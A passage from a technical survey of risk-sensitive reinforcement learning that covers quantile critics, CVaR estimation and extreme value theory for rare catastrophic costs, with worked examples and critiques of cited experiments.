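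The five errors also contain the same observed cost, which cancels when the program computes their deviations from their average. So even a catastrophic cost leaves v and κ unchanged at that update. The term measures disagreement among the critics and is not directly connected to heavy-tailed costs.

In the experiments with Soft Actor-Critic, the learned shape improved several learning curves, including those for the simulated cheetah and hopper robots, but made little or no difference on other tasks. The second term often performed about as well as a simpler version without kurtosis. Kim and colleagues added disturbances to the discrete control tasks, and the differences were smaller and mixed without them. The shape-based weights did not bring the same improvement to deep Q-learning. The experiments did not include a direct comparison with a Student-t loss.

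Kim and colleagues do not report how many random seeds they used, because they had no reliable record of the runs. Without that number, readers cannot judge whether the differences between the curves exceed the usual variation between runs. The results justify examining the distribution of TD errors, but they are weak evidence for this loss.

### When a robust loss hides the danger

A robust loss makes learning steadier by reducing the influence of rare, extreme errors. This does little harm if those errors come from overshooting updates or from bad estimates in unfamiliar states. But if they come from real costs, they may be the only evidence in the data that such large costs can occur.

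Patterson and colleagues defend discounting large errors with the example of Cliff World, where an agent walks along a cliff and receives a large penalty if it steps off. The exact size of the penalty doesn't matter because stepping off always brings it, so the agent only has to learn that stepping off is worse than walking on. The size does matter if the disaster is a rare outcome of an otherwise attractive action. Suppose the agent must choose between action B and a safe action that always costs 5. Minimizing the squared error gives an estimated cost of 10 for B, so the agent chooses the safe action. Minimizing the Huber loss with a threshold of 1 gives an estimate of 0.11 for B, so the agent takes the gamble, which is a mistake even for a risk-neutral agent.

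Clipping affects a variance estimate just as much. Sherstan and colleagues showed that a critic can learn the variance of the return from squared TD errors. If the program first clips the TD errors to between −1 and 1, the estimated variance cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99, this limits the estimated standard deviation to about 7, however much the returns actually vary.

Whether to use a robust loss therefore depends on what the critic estimates. A robust loss suits estimates of the expected return when the errors are heavy-tailed but roughly symmetric within each state, as in the stock-return example. The designer should first check the symmetry on rescaled errors. If the costs are skewed, a growing threshold is safer than a fixed one, and the squared error is safer still as long as training remains stable.

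Estimates of variance, CVaR and other tail measures should use the raw costs. A critic trained on expectiles should too, because expectiles depend on the size of extreme costs. If the critic is unstable, a smaller step size or a larger batch reduces the noise without removing rare costs from the data.

When most of the instability comes from bootstrapping, the designer can reverse the approach of Bossaerts and colleagues. They give extreme rewards less weight and leave the bootstrapped part alone, which makes sense for an agent that maximizes only average reward. A risk-averse agent could keep every observed reward at full weight and limit only how far the critic's estimate of the next state can move the target. This suggestion follows from the arithmetic above but still needs an experiment. Clipping the next estimate can hide a danger several steps ahead, so the program should also log every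 error it limits, with the state, action and raw reward.

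## Learning the return distribution by quantiles

For each state and action, a quantile critic learns from data to output a set of quantiles of the return, such as the values that 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% of outcomes stay below. It doesn't assume that the return's distribution has a particular shape. Distributional reinforcement learning refers to any method whose critic learns the distribution of the return instead of only its mean.

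### The distributional update

An ordinary TD target is one number. In distributional learning the target is a whole distribution:

G(s, a) has the same distribution as c + γG(s′, a′)

The program takes the critic's distribution for the next state and action, multiplies every outcome by γ and adds c. Over many transitions, these targets mix in proportion to how often each next state occurs.

In the earlier example, where a calm state follows nine times out of ten and a busy state otherwise, the Gaussian critic put the worst tenth of outcomes at 54 instead of 82. A critic with ten quantiles would correctly learn nine values of 2 and one of 82. It would lose only the spread within the busy state, so its standard deviation would be 24 instead of 24.8.

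Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) proved in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* that this process converges for a fixed policy. Each round of updating and reducing the result to quantiles shrinks the largest gap between any two critics by at least the factor γ, so all starting points lead to the same estimates. Those estimates can still differ from the true quantiles because every round discards some information.

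### One step of quantile regression

To learn the quantile at level τ, the critic minimises the pinball loss. With θ for the estimate and y for the target, it is

loss = τ(y − θ) if y is above θ, and (1 − τ)(θ − y) otherwise

A training step with step size η therefore raises θ by ητ when the target is above θ and lowers it by η(1 − τ) when the target is below. For example, action B costs 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. If the estimate of its 95% quantile is 50 and η = 1, a cost of 100 raises the estimate by 0.95 and a cost of 0 lowers it by 0.05. The average change per try is 0.1 × 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.05 = +0.05, so the estimate climbs to 100. For the 85% quantile, the average change is −0.05, so the estimate falls to 0.

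A cost of a million would also raise the estimate by only 0.95. Extreme errors therefore can't destabilise the critic. Limiting their effect does no harm here, because a quantile depends only on the order of the outcomes. Dabney and colleagues swap the two weights in their text, but their formula is right. A program that followed the text would learn the 5% quantile instead of the 95% quantile.

With bootstrapping, the critic compares each of its quantiles with all the quantiles of the target and moves it by η × (τ − the share of targets below it). Suppose a critic's quantiles at levels of 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5% are 0, 5, 10 and 40. It observes a cost of 2, and its quantiles for the next state are 0, 0, 10 and 90. Without discounting, the targets are 2, 2, 12 and 92. Three of the four are below 40, so with η = 8 the top quantile moves by 8 × (0.875 − 0.75) = 1, to 41. The others move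 to 1, 4 and 11.

Many programs use a Huber version of this loss, which shifts the learned value by at most the threshold κ. This shift is negligible when κ is 1 and costs are in the tens. But if the program scales all costs to well below 1, every error falls in the quadratic part of the loss and the critic learns expectiles instead of quantiles.

### Fixed levels and implicit quantile networks

Dabney and colleagues' algorithm, QR-DQN, has N outputs, each of which estimates the return at a fixed quantile level. The levels are the midpoints of N equal intervals between 0 and 100%, so with N = 32 the highest is 98.4%. An earlier algorithm, C51, instead fixed a grid of possible returns and learned the probability of each, so the designer had to know the range of returns in advance. On the Atari games, the Huber version of QR-DQN had a median score of 211% of the human level, compared with 178%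 for C51. But both agents chose actions by their average return, so these scores are not evidence that either agent estimated the tails accurately.

An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the level τ as an extra input and outputs the quantile at that level. Training draws the levels at random between 0 and 1. The designer can later query any level, including 99.9%, but the output is useful only if the network has learned from levels near it. With 32 random levels per update, only about 28% of updates include a level in the top 1%.

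### Reading CVaR off the quantiles

CVaR at level α is the average of all quantiles above 1 − α. With an IQN, the program draws random levels between 1 − α and 1 and averages the network's outputs at those levels. With fixed quantiles, it averages the highest ones, sometimes with only partial weight on the lowest of them. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact formula for outcomes with any weights. For 32 quantiles and α = 10%, the worst tenth is 3.2 quantiles, so the program adds the top three and a fifth of the fourth, then divides by 3.2.

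The table shows the result for a critic whose 32 quantiles are all exactly right.

| α | A: true | A: 32 quantiles | B: true | B: 32 quantiles | C: true | C: 32 quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34 | 34 | 20 | 19 | 29 | 28 |
| 10% | 63 | 62 | 100 | 94 | 60 | 56 |
| 1% | 90 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 131 | 76 |
| 0.1% | 111 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 277 | 76 |

At 50% and 10%, the quantile critic does well on all three actions, including B, for which the Gaussian critic's 10% estimate was 63 instead of 100. At 1% it fails because the worst 1% lies entirely inside the top quantile's share, which makes the estimate the same for every α below 3.1%. Its estimate for C is 76, further from the true 131 than the Gaussian critic's 90, and it doesn't distinguish A from C. Longer training would not help, since the quantiles are already exact. Getting ten outputs inside the worst 1% would take 1,000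 equally spaced quantiles.

### WCSAC with a quantile critic

Yang and colleagues replaced the Gaussian cost critic in WCSAC with an IQN and compared the two versions on simulated robots. In PointGoal, a simple robot drives to a goal past hazards and a fragile vase. In CarButton, a car must press the right button while avoiding hazards, moving objects and the wrong buttons. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the episode's cost, which is limited to 25. The figures come from 1,000 test episodes, 100 for each of ten training runs.

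| Task | Critic | α in the constraint | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | Gaussian | 100% | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 |
| PointGoal | Quantile | 100% | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 |
| PointGoal | Gaussian | 50% | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| PointGoal | Quantile | 50% | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 |
| CarButton | Gaussian | 100% | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| CarButton | Quantile | 100% | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
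| CarButton | Gaussian | 50% | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| CarButton | Quantile | 50% | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

The quantile version met its limit in every row, and the Gaussian version met it in none. On a third, easier task with one hazard and a limit of 8, both versions met the limit at α = 50%.

Most of this improvement has little to do with the tail, because the Gaussian critic got even the mean wrong on these tasks. At α = 100%, where the constraint uses only the mean, changing the critic cut the mean cost from 40.4 to 23.4 on PointGoal and from 65.0 to 24.0 on CarButton. Yang and colleagues suspect that quantile regression improves exploration and avoids overfitting, but they did not test this. The two quantile rows for each task show the effect of constraining the tail, which reduced the cost in the worst half from 28.7 to 22.6 on PointGoal and from 32.3 to 20.1 on CarButton.

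Safety greatly reduced reward. On CarButton, the agent without a cost limit had a return of 21.4, while the safest one had 0.6. The experiments also focused on the worst half of episodes, which is too broad to be much of a tail, so they don't show whether the critic would be accurate at 1%.

### One network read at two risk levels

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, tested an IQN that he trained once and then read in two ways. The agent manages the stock of a shop for ten periods. Demand usually averages 3 units, but one period in five comes from a distribution with an average of 10. Each sale brings in 5 and each unit of unmet demand costs 8. After 50,000 training episodes, one version chose orders by the average of all quantiles and the other by the average of the worst 5%. Rawat repeated this for ten training runs and compared the results with a policy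 from exact dynamic programming. In costs, where a negative number is a profit, the results were:

| Policy | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 5% | CVaR, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dynamic programming | −40.4 | 51.5 | 95.6 |
| IQN, all quantiles | −34.9 | 57.5 | 98.0 |
| IQN, worst 5% | −36.4 | 55.3 | 97.8 |

Averaging only the worst quantiles lowered CVaR at 5% by 2.2 without harming the mean. At 1%, the two ways of averaging gave nearly the same CVaR. The exact policy had the best mean and a better tail than either. Errors in the learned network therefore mattered more than the choice of quantiles to average.

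Sampling only the worst quantile levels does not guarantee a CVaR-optimal policy, although Rawat writes that it yields one. The network learned its quantiles from targets that assume the agent takes the action with the best average return at every later step. The worst 5% of these quantiles therefore describe the risk of taking one action and then acting risk-neutrally, but the risk-averse agent makes a risk-averse choice at every step. Even a network trained on the right policy would lack the record of past costs that the optimal policy for the CVaR of an episode needs.

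### Thin data and crossing quantiles

More outputs don't create more data. For n independent returns, the variance of an estimated quantile is approximately

τ(1 − τ) / (n f²)

where f is the density of the return at that quantile. The numerator shrinks towards the tail, but f² shrinks faster. For 1,000 returns from action C, the standard error is 0.7 at the median, 1.6 at the 90% quantile, 9 at 99% and roughly 60 at 99.9%, where only one return is expected to lie beyond the quantile. For action A the last two figures are 3.5 and 9. A heavy tail therefore makes the extreme quantiles larger and also much harder to learn, which is why some methods replace the top quantiles with a fitted tail.

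The formula doesn't apply where the distribution jumps. The 90% quantile of action B is exactly at the jump from 0 to 100. With large samples, the estimate is 0 about half the time and 100 otherwise, depending on whether slightly less or more than a tenth of the outcomes were bad.

Noise can also put the quantiles in the wrong order. For example, a critic might output 80 at the 97% level and 74 at the 99% level, which is impossible for any distribution. This can happen because the critic's outputs are separate functions of the state, and the pinball loss does not force the 99% output to be higher than the 97% output. Even with perfect data, two straight lines fitted to different quantiles will cross somewhere unless they are parallel, often in a region with few observations.

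Sorting the outputs restores the order and can raise but never lower the estimated CVaR of a cost. The network can instead output the lowest quantile and a series of positive increments, which makes crossing impossible. Neither remedy makes the values more reliable than the data allow. Frequent crossings among the top outputs are a sign that the critic has not learned that part of the distribution, but a critic without crossings can be just as wrong.

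### How bootstrapping carries tail errors backwards

The tail at one state often comes from the ordinary outcomes of a rare later state. Suppose the critic's estimates for the busy state are all 30 too low because few training samples come from that state. One step earlier, the error in the mean is only 3, since the busy state follows one time in ten. But the worst tenth of outcomes all come from the busy state, so the error in CVaR at 10% is the full 30. In a long task, only discounting is sure to reduce such an error as it propagates to earlier states, and it does so slowly when γ is close to 1.

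A critic with fixed quantiles can also miss a rare, large cost entirely. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a cost of 1,000, and no discounting. At least one such cost occurs in 9.6% of episodes, and the CVaR of the total cost at the 10% level is 1,000.

At the last step, the cost is 0 with probability 99%. A critic with 32 quantiles learns a value of 0 for all of them, because its highest quantile is at the 98.4% level. One step earlier, the target is that step's cost plus 0, so all 32 quantiles are again 0. The same happens at every step back to the start, where the critic's CVaR is 0. If the same critic had learned from complete episodes instead of its own estimates, its top three quantiles at the start would have been 1,000 and its CVaR about 940. The error occurs even with α = 10%, although 32 quantiles can represent that part of the final distribution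 well.

An IQN has no highest quantile level, so it could in principle represent the 1% chance, but it has to learn a sudden jump in a range of levels that training rarely samples.

### From quantile error to CVaR error

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, proved a bound that links the two kinds of error:

|true CVaR − critic's CVaR| ≤ δ / √α

Here δ is the root mean square error of the critic's quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1. In the worst case, all the squared error lies in the worst fraction α of those levels. The mean squared error there is then δ²/α, so CVaR, the average of the quantiles in that fraction, is off by at most δ/√α. With δ = 2, CVaR can be off by 2.8 at α = 50%, by 6.3 at 10% and by 20 at 1%.

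The bound doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, but calculating it requires δ, which requires the true quantiles at every level. The return must also have finite variance, since otherwise δ is infinite for any critic with finite outputs. For action C and 32 exact quantiles, each representing its share of the outcomes, δ is about 13. The bound is 41 at α = 10% and 130 at 1%, while the actual errors are 5 and 55.

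Keswani and colleagues note that subtracting δ/√α from the cost limit would guarantee safety. They leave out this margin in their experiments because δ is unknown, and they argue that δ is small because the training loss quickly becomes low. That argument is weak because the loss measures how well the critic fits targets made from its own estimates. In the ten-step example, the loss would settle at its minimum even though the critic missed the danger completely.

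Their algorithm used 32 quantiles and α = 50%, and it had the lowest average cost on seven of ten simulated robot tasks. These results support the algorithm as a whole at a mild level of risk. They don't test the bound, because the comparison measured average cost and not the accuracy of the critic's CVaR.

### Characteristic functions and weighted outcomes

A critic with 32 quantiles can't represent a 1% chance because the quantiles all have equal weight. A critic that learns both the outcomes and their probabilities could store that case as 0 with probability 99% and 1,000 with probability 1%. One of Trinh and colleagues' planning algorithms similarly keeps every distinct sampled value with its own weight. It needs more memory as the search goes on, and capping the number of values introduces error again.

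Mousseau, Kastner and colleagues (2026), in *φTD*, train such critics through the characteristic function, which is the average of exp(iωG) for each frequency ω. It determines the distribution completely, and the distributional update becomes simple. For a transition with cost c, the target is

exp(iωc) × (next characteristic function at γω)

The critic minimises the squared difference at randomly drawn frequencies. This works for any family of distributions whose characteristic function has a formula, including mixtures of Gaussians and outcomes with learned weights. When the family consists of equally weighted outcomes, the expected updates match those of quantile TD learning except for the step size.

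In a test on data with known distributions, the new loss improved on quantile regression for a Gaussian, a Gaussian mixture and a skewed distribution. For the Gaussian mixture, it roughly halved the Wasserstein error, from 0.37 to 0.19. For a heavy-tailed mixture of Cauchy distributions, the error was 0.40 with quantile regression and 0.38 with the new loss, a difference within the margin of error, and learned weights gave 0.43. The Cauchy figures can only reflect a limited sample or range, because a Cauchy distribution has no mean and so its true Wasserstein distance from any finite set of outcomes is infinite.

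The loss gives the far tail little weight. For distributions with finite variance, its ideal form equals the squared gap between the predicted and true cumulative probabilities, integrated over all costs. If the critic misses a 1% chance of an extreme cost, the gap is 0.01 and its square is 0.0001.

Choosing the right family helped far more. On the Cauchy data, a mixture of Cauchys reached a loss about 17 times lower than equally weighted outcomes, while a mixture of gamma distributions did hundreds of times worse than those outcomes. But a Cauchy mixture has an infinite CVaR at every level, so the best-fitting family is useless for this risk measure. Mousseau and colleagues also trained agents to trade options with α = 25%. Averaged over ten runs, a Gaussian mixture achieved a CVaR of −0.0126 in costs, against −0.0089 for QR-DQN. They give no error bars, and at 25% the comparison doesn't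 test the part of the tail where 32 quantiles fail.

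## Fitting the tail with extreme value theory

A critic with 32 quantiles gives the same CVaR at 1% and at 0.1%. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that insurers use for large claims and climate scientists use for heavy rainfall, can estimate risk further into the tail. It fits a curve to the moderately bad outcomes, which are fairly common, and extends it to the very bad ones, which may be missing from the data.

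### The theorem and the generalized Pareto distribution

The peaks-over-threshold method keeps only the costs above a high threshold u. For each of these costs X, it records the excess, X − u. The distribution of the excess is

F_u(y) = P(X − u ≤ y | X > u)

Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan in 1974, and James Pickands in 1975, proved that for most common distributions the excess takes on one standard form as the threshold rises. This form is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

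G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or 1 − exp(−y/σ) when ξ = 0

Here σ is the scale and ξ the shape. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem states that, with a suitable scale for each threshold,

the largest gap |F_u(y) − G(y)| over all y → 0 as u approaches the highest possible cost

For a cost without an upper limit, "the highest possible cost" means infinity. The theorem's only condition is that the largest of n costs, suitably shifted and rescaled, must have a limiting distribution as n grows. Actions A and C satisfy this condition, but action B doesn't, because it has a positive probability of costing exactly 100, its highest cost.

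The shape determines how heavy the tail is:

| Shape | Tail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ξ below 0 | ends at u − σ/ξ | any uniform distribution, ξ = −1 |
| ξ = 0 | falls off roughly exponentially | action A (Gaussian) |
| ξ above 0 | power law with tail index 1/ξ | action C (Student-t), ξ = 1/3 |

When the shape parameter ξ is positive, the moment of order r is finite only if ξ < 1/r. The mean and CVaR are therefore finite only if ξ < 1, the variance only if ξ < 1/2, and the fourth moment only if ξ < 1/4.

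### One fit by hand

Suppose 2,000 episodes have produced 100 costs above a threshold of 10. The excesses have a mean of 5 and a variance of 75. The simplest fit chooses the GPD with the same mean and variance:

ξ = ½ × (1 − mean²/variance) = ½ × (1 − 25/75) = 1/3

σ = mean × (1 − ξ) = 5 × 2/3 = 3.33

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, give the formula that turns such a fit into a CVaR. With s for the share of costs above the threshold divided by α, it is

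CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

At α = 0.1%, s is 0.05/0.001 = 50, and its cube root is 3.68. The estimate is 10 + 5 × [1 + 3 × 2.68], or about 55. Without the fit, the estimate would be the average of the two largest costs, since 0.1% of 2,000 is 2.

The CVaR depends heavily on the tail's shape this far into the tail. An exponential tail (ξ = 0) with the same mean excess would give a CVaR of only 35, rather than 55. Even if the tail is exactly a GPD, a maximum-likelihood fit to 100 excesses has a standard error of about 0.13 in ξ and about 18 in the CVaR. Averaging the two largest costs instead gives a standard error of about 26, so the fit is an improvement, but its estimate is still rough.

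The moment fit needs a finite variance, so it assumes the shape ξ is below 1/2, and its formula can't return anything higher. If the true shape is 0.8, the fit will understate the tail however much data it has. For shapes above 1/4, the sample variance is also very noisy. For example, if the largest of the 100 costs is 70, leaving out that one episode lowers the estimate of ξ to 0.28 and the CVaR from 55 to 46.

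Maximum likelihood works for larger values of the shape parameter than the moment fit does, and it is less influenced by a single extreme cost. But Davar and colleagues used the moment fit in their application because it was more stable in their tests.

### Choosing the threshold

The theorem holds only in the limit, so a low threshold gives a biased fit. A high threshold leaves few excesses, which makes the fit noisy. The table shows CVaR at α = 0.1% for actions A and C, from a moment fit with exact means and variances. Unlimited data would give the same fit, so any error in these values is bias rather than noise.

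| | A (Gaussian) | C (Student-t) |
|---|---|---|
| True CVaR | 111 | 277 |
| GPD above the mean | 91 | 232 |
| GPD above the 95% quantile | 110 | 280 |

With the threshold at the mean, the fit for A has a negative shape parameter and a maximum cost of 98, although A's cost exceeds 103 once in a thousand tries. With the threshold at the 95% quantile, the same procedure is nearly right for both actions. Neither a Gaussian critic nor one with 32 quantiles could distinguish A from C at this level.

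No threshold works for action B. If the threshold is between 0 and 100, every excess has the same size, so the variance is zero and the moment formula divides by zero. If the threshold is above 100, there are no excesses to fit.

Statisticians often choose the threshold by looking at plots, but an agent needs a new threshold at every update because its costs change with its policy. *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Bader, Yan and Zhang, 2016) describes a method that fits a GPD above each of a series of candidate thresholds and tests each fit. A stopping rule then determines how many of the lower candidates to reject while limiting the expected share of rejections that are false. The method uses the lowest remaining candidate.

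A threshold can pass the test and still be too low. Only 40 of 2,000 costs exceed the 98% quantile, and a test on 40 excesses detects only large misfits. Choosing the threshold also adds uncertainty that a standard error for one fixed threshold leaves out. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) addresses this problem.

Another remedy is to correct the bias. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop and Godin, 2021) derives an expression for the error that the threshold causes and an estimator that removes this error as the sample grows. This allows a much lower threshold, so the fit can use more of the data.

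### Training a policy on the fitted CVaR

Davar and colleagues built the fit into a policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the policy's parameters to lower the risk. Their algorithm, POTPG, has no critic. It runs a batch of complete episodes, adds up the cost of each, chooses a threshold and computes the fitted CVaR. Then it changes one policy parameter slightly, runs a new batch with the same random numbers and threshold, and measures how much the CVaR changes. It repeats this for every parameter before it updates the policy. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, it uses the average of the worst costs instead.

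The printed update adds the gradient of the CVaR to the parameters, which would raise the risk. A program has to subtract it.

The controlled test of POTPG had one policy parameter, θ, and costs that followed a GPD with shape 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The scale was (θ − 0.4)² + 2, so the best θ was 0.4. Each update used 2,000 costs to estimate CVaR at α = 0.2%, so the plain average used only the four largest costs. Over 50 runs, POTPG approached the best θ faster than training on the plain average did, and its lead was greater at higher shape values. Its CVaR estimates were clearly better only when the shape was 0.8.

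This test favours the method because the excesses of a GPD over any threshold also follow a GPD, so the choice of threshold doesn't bias the fit. The test also involves no trade-off between the average and the tail. Changing θ rescales every cost by the same factor, so an agent that minimised the mean would choose the same θ.

The second test was closer to a real problem. A bank has sold an option that lets the buyer purchase a stock at a fixed price in 26 weeks. The bank can offset its risk by buying other options, but these are expensive. The policy has a single parameter, which is the share of one component of the risk that the bank offsets.

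A brute-force search with a million simulated price paths for each setting found a best share of about 60%, with a CVaR of 40.4 at α = 0.1%. Over 100 runs, POTPG came closer to this answer than the plain average. Its advantage was larger with 1,000 paths per update than with 10,000, as expected, since 0.1% of 1,000 paths is a single path. Neither method converged to the exact optimum, because both estimates are biased in finite samples.

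POTPG is practical only for policies with few parameters, because each parameter needs its own batch of episodes. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) removes this limitation when the simulator is differentiable. A program can then trace how each parameter affects every cost, then the mean and variance of the excesses, then ξ and σ, and finally the CVaR, which gives the whole gradient from one batch. The paper's network has about 9,900 parameters, so POTPG would need about 9,900 extra batches per update.

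The program holds the threshold fixed while it computes the gradient. Pérez Mendoza and Godin proved that, under mild conditions, the gradient is then exact for the given sample. They also proved that the CVaR estimate converges to the true value if the excesses follow a GPD exactly and ξ is below 1/2.

The implementation sets negative shape estimates to zero, which is conservative when the tail is bounded. It also rejects thresholds whose estimated shape is above 0.99, but this check never triggers because the moment formula can't return a value above 1/2.

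### What the neural hedging policy gained

In the main experiment, the bank had sold an option to buy a stock, initially priced at 100, for 140 after 63 trading days. The option would pay out only if the price rose a lot. The simulated price could jump upwards, but the chance of a jump during the 63 days was about 2.5%. The network set how much stock to hold each day. One version trained on the fitted CVaR at α = 0.1%, and an otherwise identical version trained on the plain average of the worst 0.1% of costs.

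Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested the policies on 100,000 ordinary price paths and 3,000 extreme ones, drawn from the 0.1% of paths where the option paid out the most. The hedging error is the bank's loss at the end, so a negative error is a gain.

| Hedging error | Ordinary paths, plain average | Ordinary paths, fitted tail | Extreme paths, plain average | Extreme paths, fitted tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
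| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95% quantile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The fitted tail reduced the mean error on the extreme paths by 43%. This barely affects the overall mean, because a difference of 7.5 on one path in a thousand changes it by less than 0.01.

But the result does not establish a lower CVaR. CVaR at 0.1% averages each policy's own worst paths, which may not be the ones where the option pays out the most. The two versions reached about the same CVaR on validation data after 20 of the 50 training epochs, although the fitted version got there faster and varied less between four runs. If the final policies also had the same CVaR, the fitted version must have had larger errors on other paths. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against assuming that overall risk fell by the same amount.

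Two of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. For the policy trained on the plain average, 5% of errors on extreme paths exceed 49, yet its largest error on the 100,000 ordinary paths was 50.1. About 100 of those ordinary paths should be extreme by the paper's definition, so about five of them should have errors above 49, probably some by a lot. The chance of a maximum as low as 50.1 is only about 1%.

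Scarce data is not a convincing explanation for the gain either. The team repeated the experiment with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 training paths, so the plain average used between 50 and 400 costs. The fitted version had lower errors on extreme paths every time, which makes a lucky training run a less likely explanation. If scarcity were the cause, the gap should have narrowed as the data grew, but the paper reports no such trend. The fitted curve may instead have changed the objective, for example by putting more weight on large payouts.

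The simulated price in this experiment has finite moments of every order, so the tail is not a power law. The experiment shows how the method performs with rare jumps, but not how it would perform with a tail like that of action C.

### Adding a fitted tail to a critic

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somayaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds the GPD into the critic. Its algorithm, EVAC (Extreme Valued Actor-Critic), has an ordinary quantile critic and two extra outputs that give ξ and σ for each state and action. The threshold is the critic's 96% quantile.

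The program builds each training target from the next state. With probability 96%, it takes a random quantile below the 96% level. Otherwise, it takes the 96% quantile and adds a random draw from that state's GPD. It then discounts the result, adds the observed cost and updates the critic by quantile regression. To train ξ and σ, it samples the critic's quantiles above the 96% level, subtracts the 96% quantile and fits a GPD to the excesses by maximum likelihood. The actor minimises CVaR at α = 5%.

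The GPD is therefore fitted only to the critic's top quantiles, which it can smooth and extend, and not to the raw costs. In the earlier ten-step example, the quantile critic output zero everywhere, so a GPD fitted to its excesses would miss the danger too. An overestimated shape parameter can also affect earlier states, because their targets include draws from the later state's tail. The convergence proof doesn't cover these problems because it treats the tail as exact and leaves out the fitting step.

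Somayaji NS and colleagues compared EVAC with three risk-averse methods whose quantile critics had no fitted tail. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner had a 5% chance of a penalty of 50 at each step when its speed exceeded 2.5. Hopper and Walker2d had similar penalties for leaning too far, and two navigation tasks had hazards with a 5% or 3% chance of penalising the robot. The failure rate is the share of time steps a robot spent beyond the limit or in a hazard, averaged over five trained agents.

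| Task | Failures, EVAC | Failures, other methods | Return, EVAC | Return, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 16.6–41.3% | 1,502 | 638–1,522 |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11.1–56.2% | 257 | 272–374 |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 14.8–20.2% | 173 | 190–588 |
| Navigation, one large hazard | 0% | 10.9–18.3% | 5.71 | 4.20–5.55 |
| Navigation, several small hazards | 2.6% | 12.9–22.3% | 5.61 | 4.87–5.51 |

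EVAC had the fewest failures on every task. On HalfCheetah its return was nearly as high as the best competitor's, but on Walker2d it had the lowest return, and when it exceeded the limit, it did so by a larger margin.

These differences are large but are weak evidence about heavy tails. Each penalty has a fixed size, so the discounted total can't exceed 5,000, and the return has no power-law tail for a GPD to fit. The penalties also aren't especially rare in the return. A cheetah that stays above the speed limit gets about five per hundred steps, and a hundred steps is roughly the agent's effective horizon with a discount factor of 0.99.

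An agent that maximized average return should have avoided most of these failures. The average penalty for a step above the speed limit of 2.5 is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, and the reward for a step in HalfCheetah is roughly the forward speed. Breaking the limit therefore raises the average return only above a speed of about 5, but the other methods exceeded the limit by 0.3 to 0.5 on average. Their critics had apparently not learned the average penalty for speeding in the 100,000 training steps, as with the Gaussian critic on the harder WCSAC tasks.

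When Somayaji NS and colleagues lowered the threshold from the 96% to the 90% quantile, EVAC's failure rate on HalfCheetah rose from 2.9% to 35%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across three agents. They attribute the increase to a worse GPD approximation at the lower threshold, which is plausible. But a method this sensitive to its threshold needs a way to choose it, and EVAC has no automatic test for that.

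They also replaced the fixed penalties with ones drawn from the positive half of a Gaussian. EVAC still had the lowest failure rate on HalfCheetah, at 0.9%, but it had the worst CVaR of the four methods. Its CVaR was 116, while the others ranged from 125 to 210 (CVaR is measured in rewards here, so higher is better). The paper defines CVaR using the critic's quantiles, so these figures may be the critic's estimates rather than measured results.

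Somayaji NS and colleagues also compared each critic's distribution with returns from test episodes. On Hopper, the Wasserstein distance was 0.64 for EVAC and 29 to 87 for the other critics. But each critic predicted the returns of its own policy. EVAC's Hopper policy avoided most penalties and nearly always had a return of about 130, which is easy to predict. A fair comparison would train every critic on the same policy.

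*EX-DRL* (Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues, 2024) adds a similar tail to a quantile critic for hedging options. They replace the extreme part of each target distribution with a heavy-tailed GPD and draw many samples from it. They report better estimates of VaR and CVaR than with quantiles alone, and higher and less variable profits. The samples, which they describe as supplementary data, contain no information beyond what went into the fit. The samples only make it easier for the critic to learn the shape of the fitted curve.

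### Using the fitted tail as a safety margin

Gao and colleagues use the GPD to set a safety margin in EVO (Extreme Value policy Optimization), an algorithm that, like WCSAC, maximises reward under a limit on cost. At each update, EVO computes the mean cost, fits a GPD to the costs above it by maximum likelihood, and requires that

mean cost + a quantile of the fitted excess ≤ limit

Suppose the limit is 25, the mean cost is 15, and half of the costs exceed the mean. If the fit gives ξ = 0.2 and σ = 6, the 60% quantile of the excess is 6. Adding this to the mean gives 21, and 80% of all costs fall below that. Since 21 is under the limit, the policy satisfies the constraint. The update also limits how far the policy can move in one step.

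The theorem requires a high threshold, and the fits for actions A and C showed that the mean is far too low. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the GPD can therefore fit poorly when extreme costs are close to ordinary ones.

The quantile level isn't fixed either. EVO raises it when the mean cost is above the limit and lowers it when the mean cost is below. A policy whose mean cost stays well below the limit therefore gradually loses its margin for the tail, which disappears when the level reaches zero. This makes EVO closer to an adaptive limit on the mean than to a constraint on a chosen tail probability.

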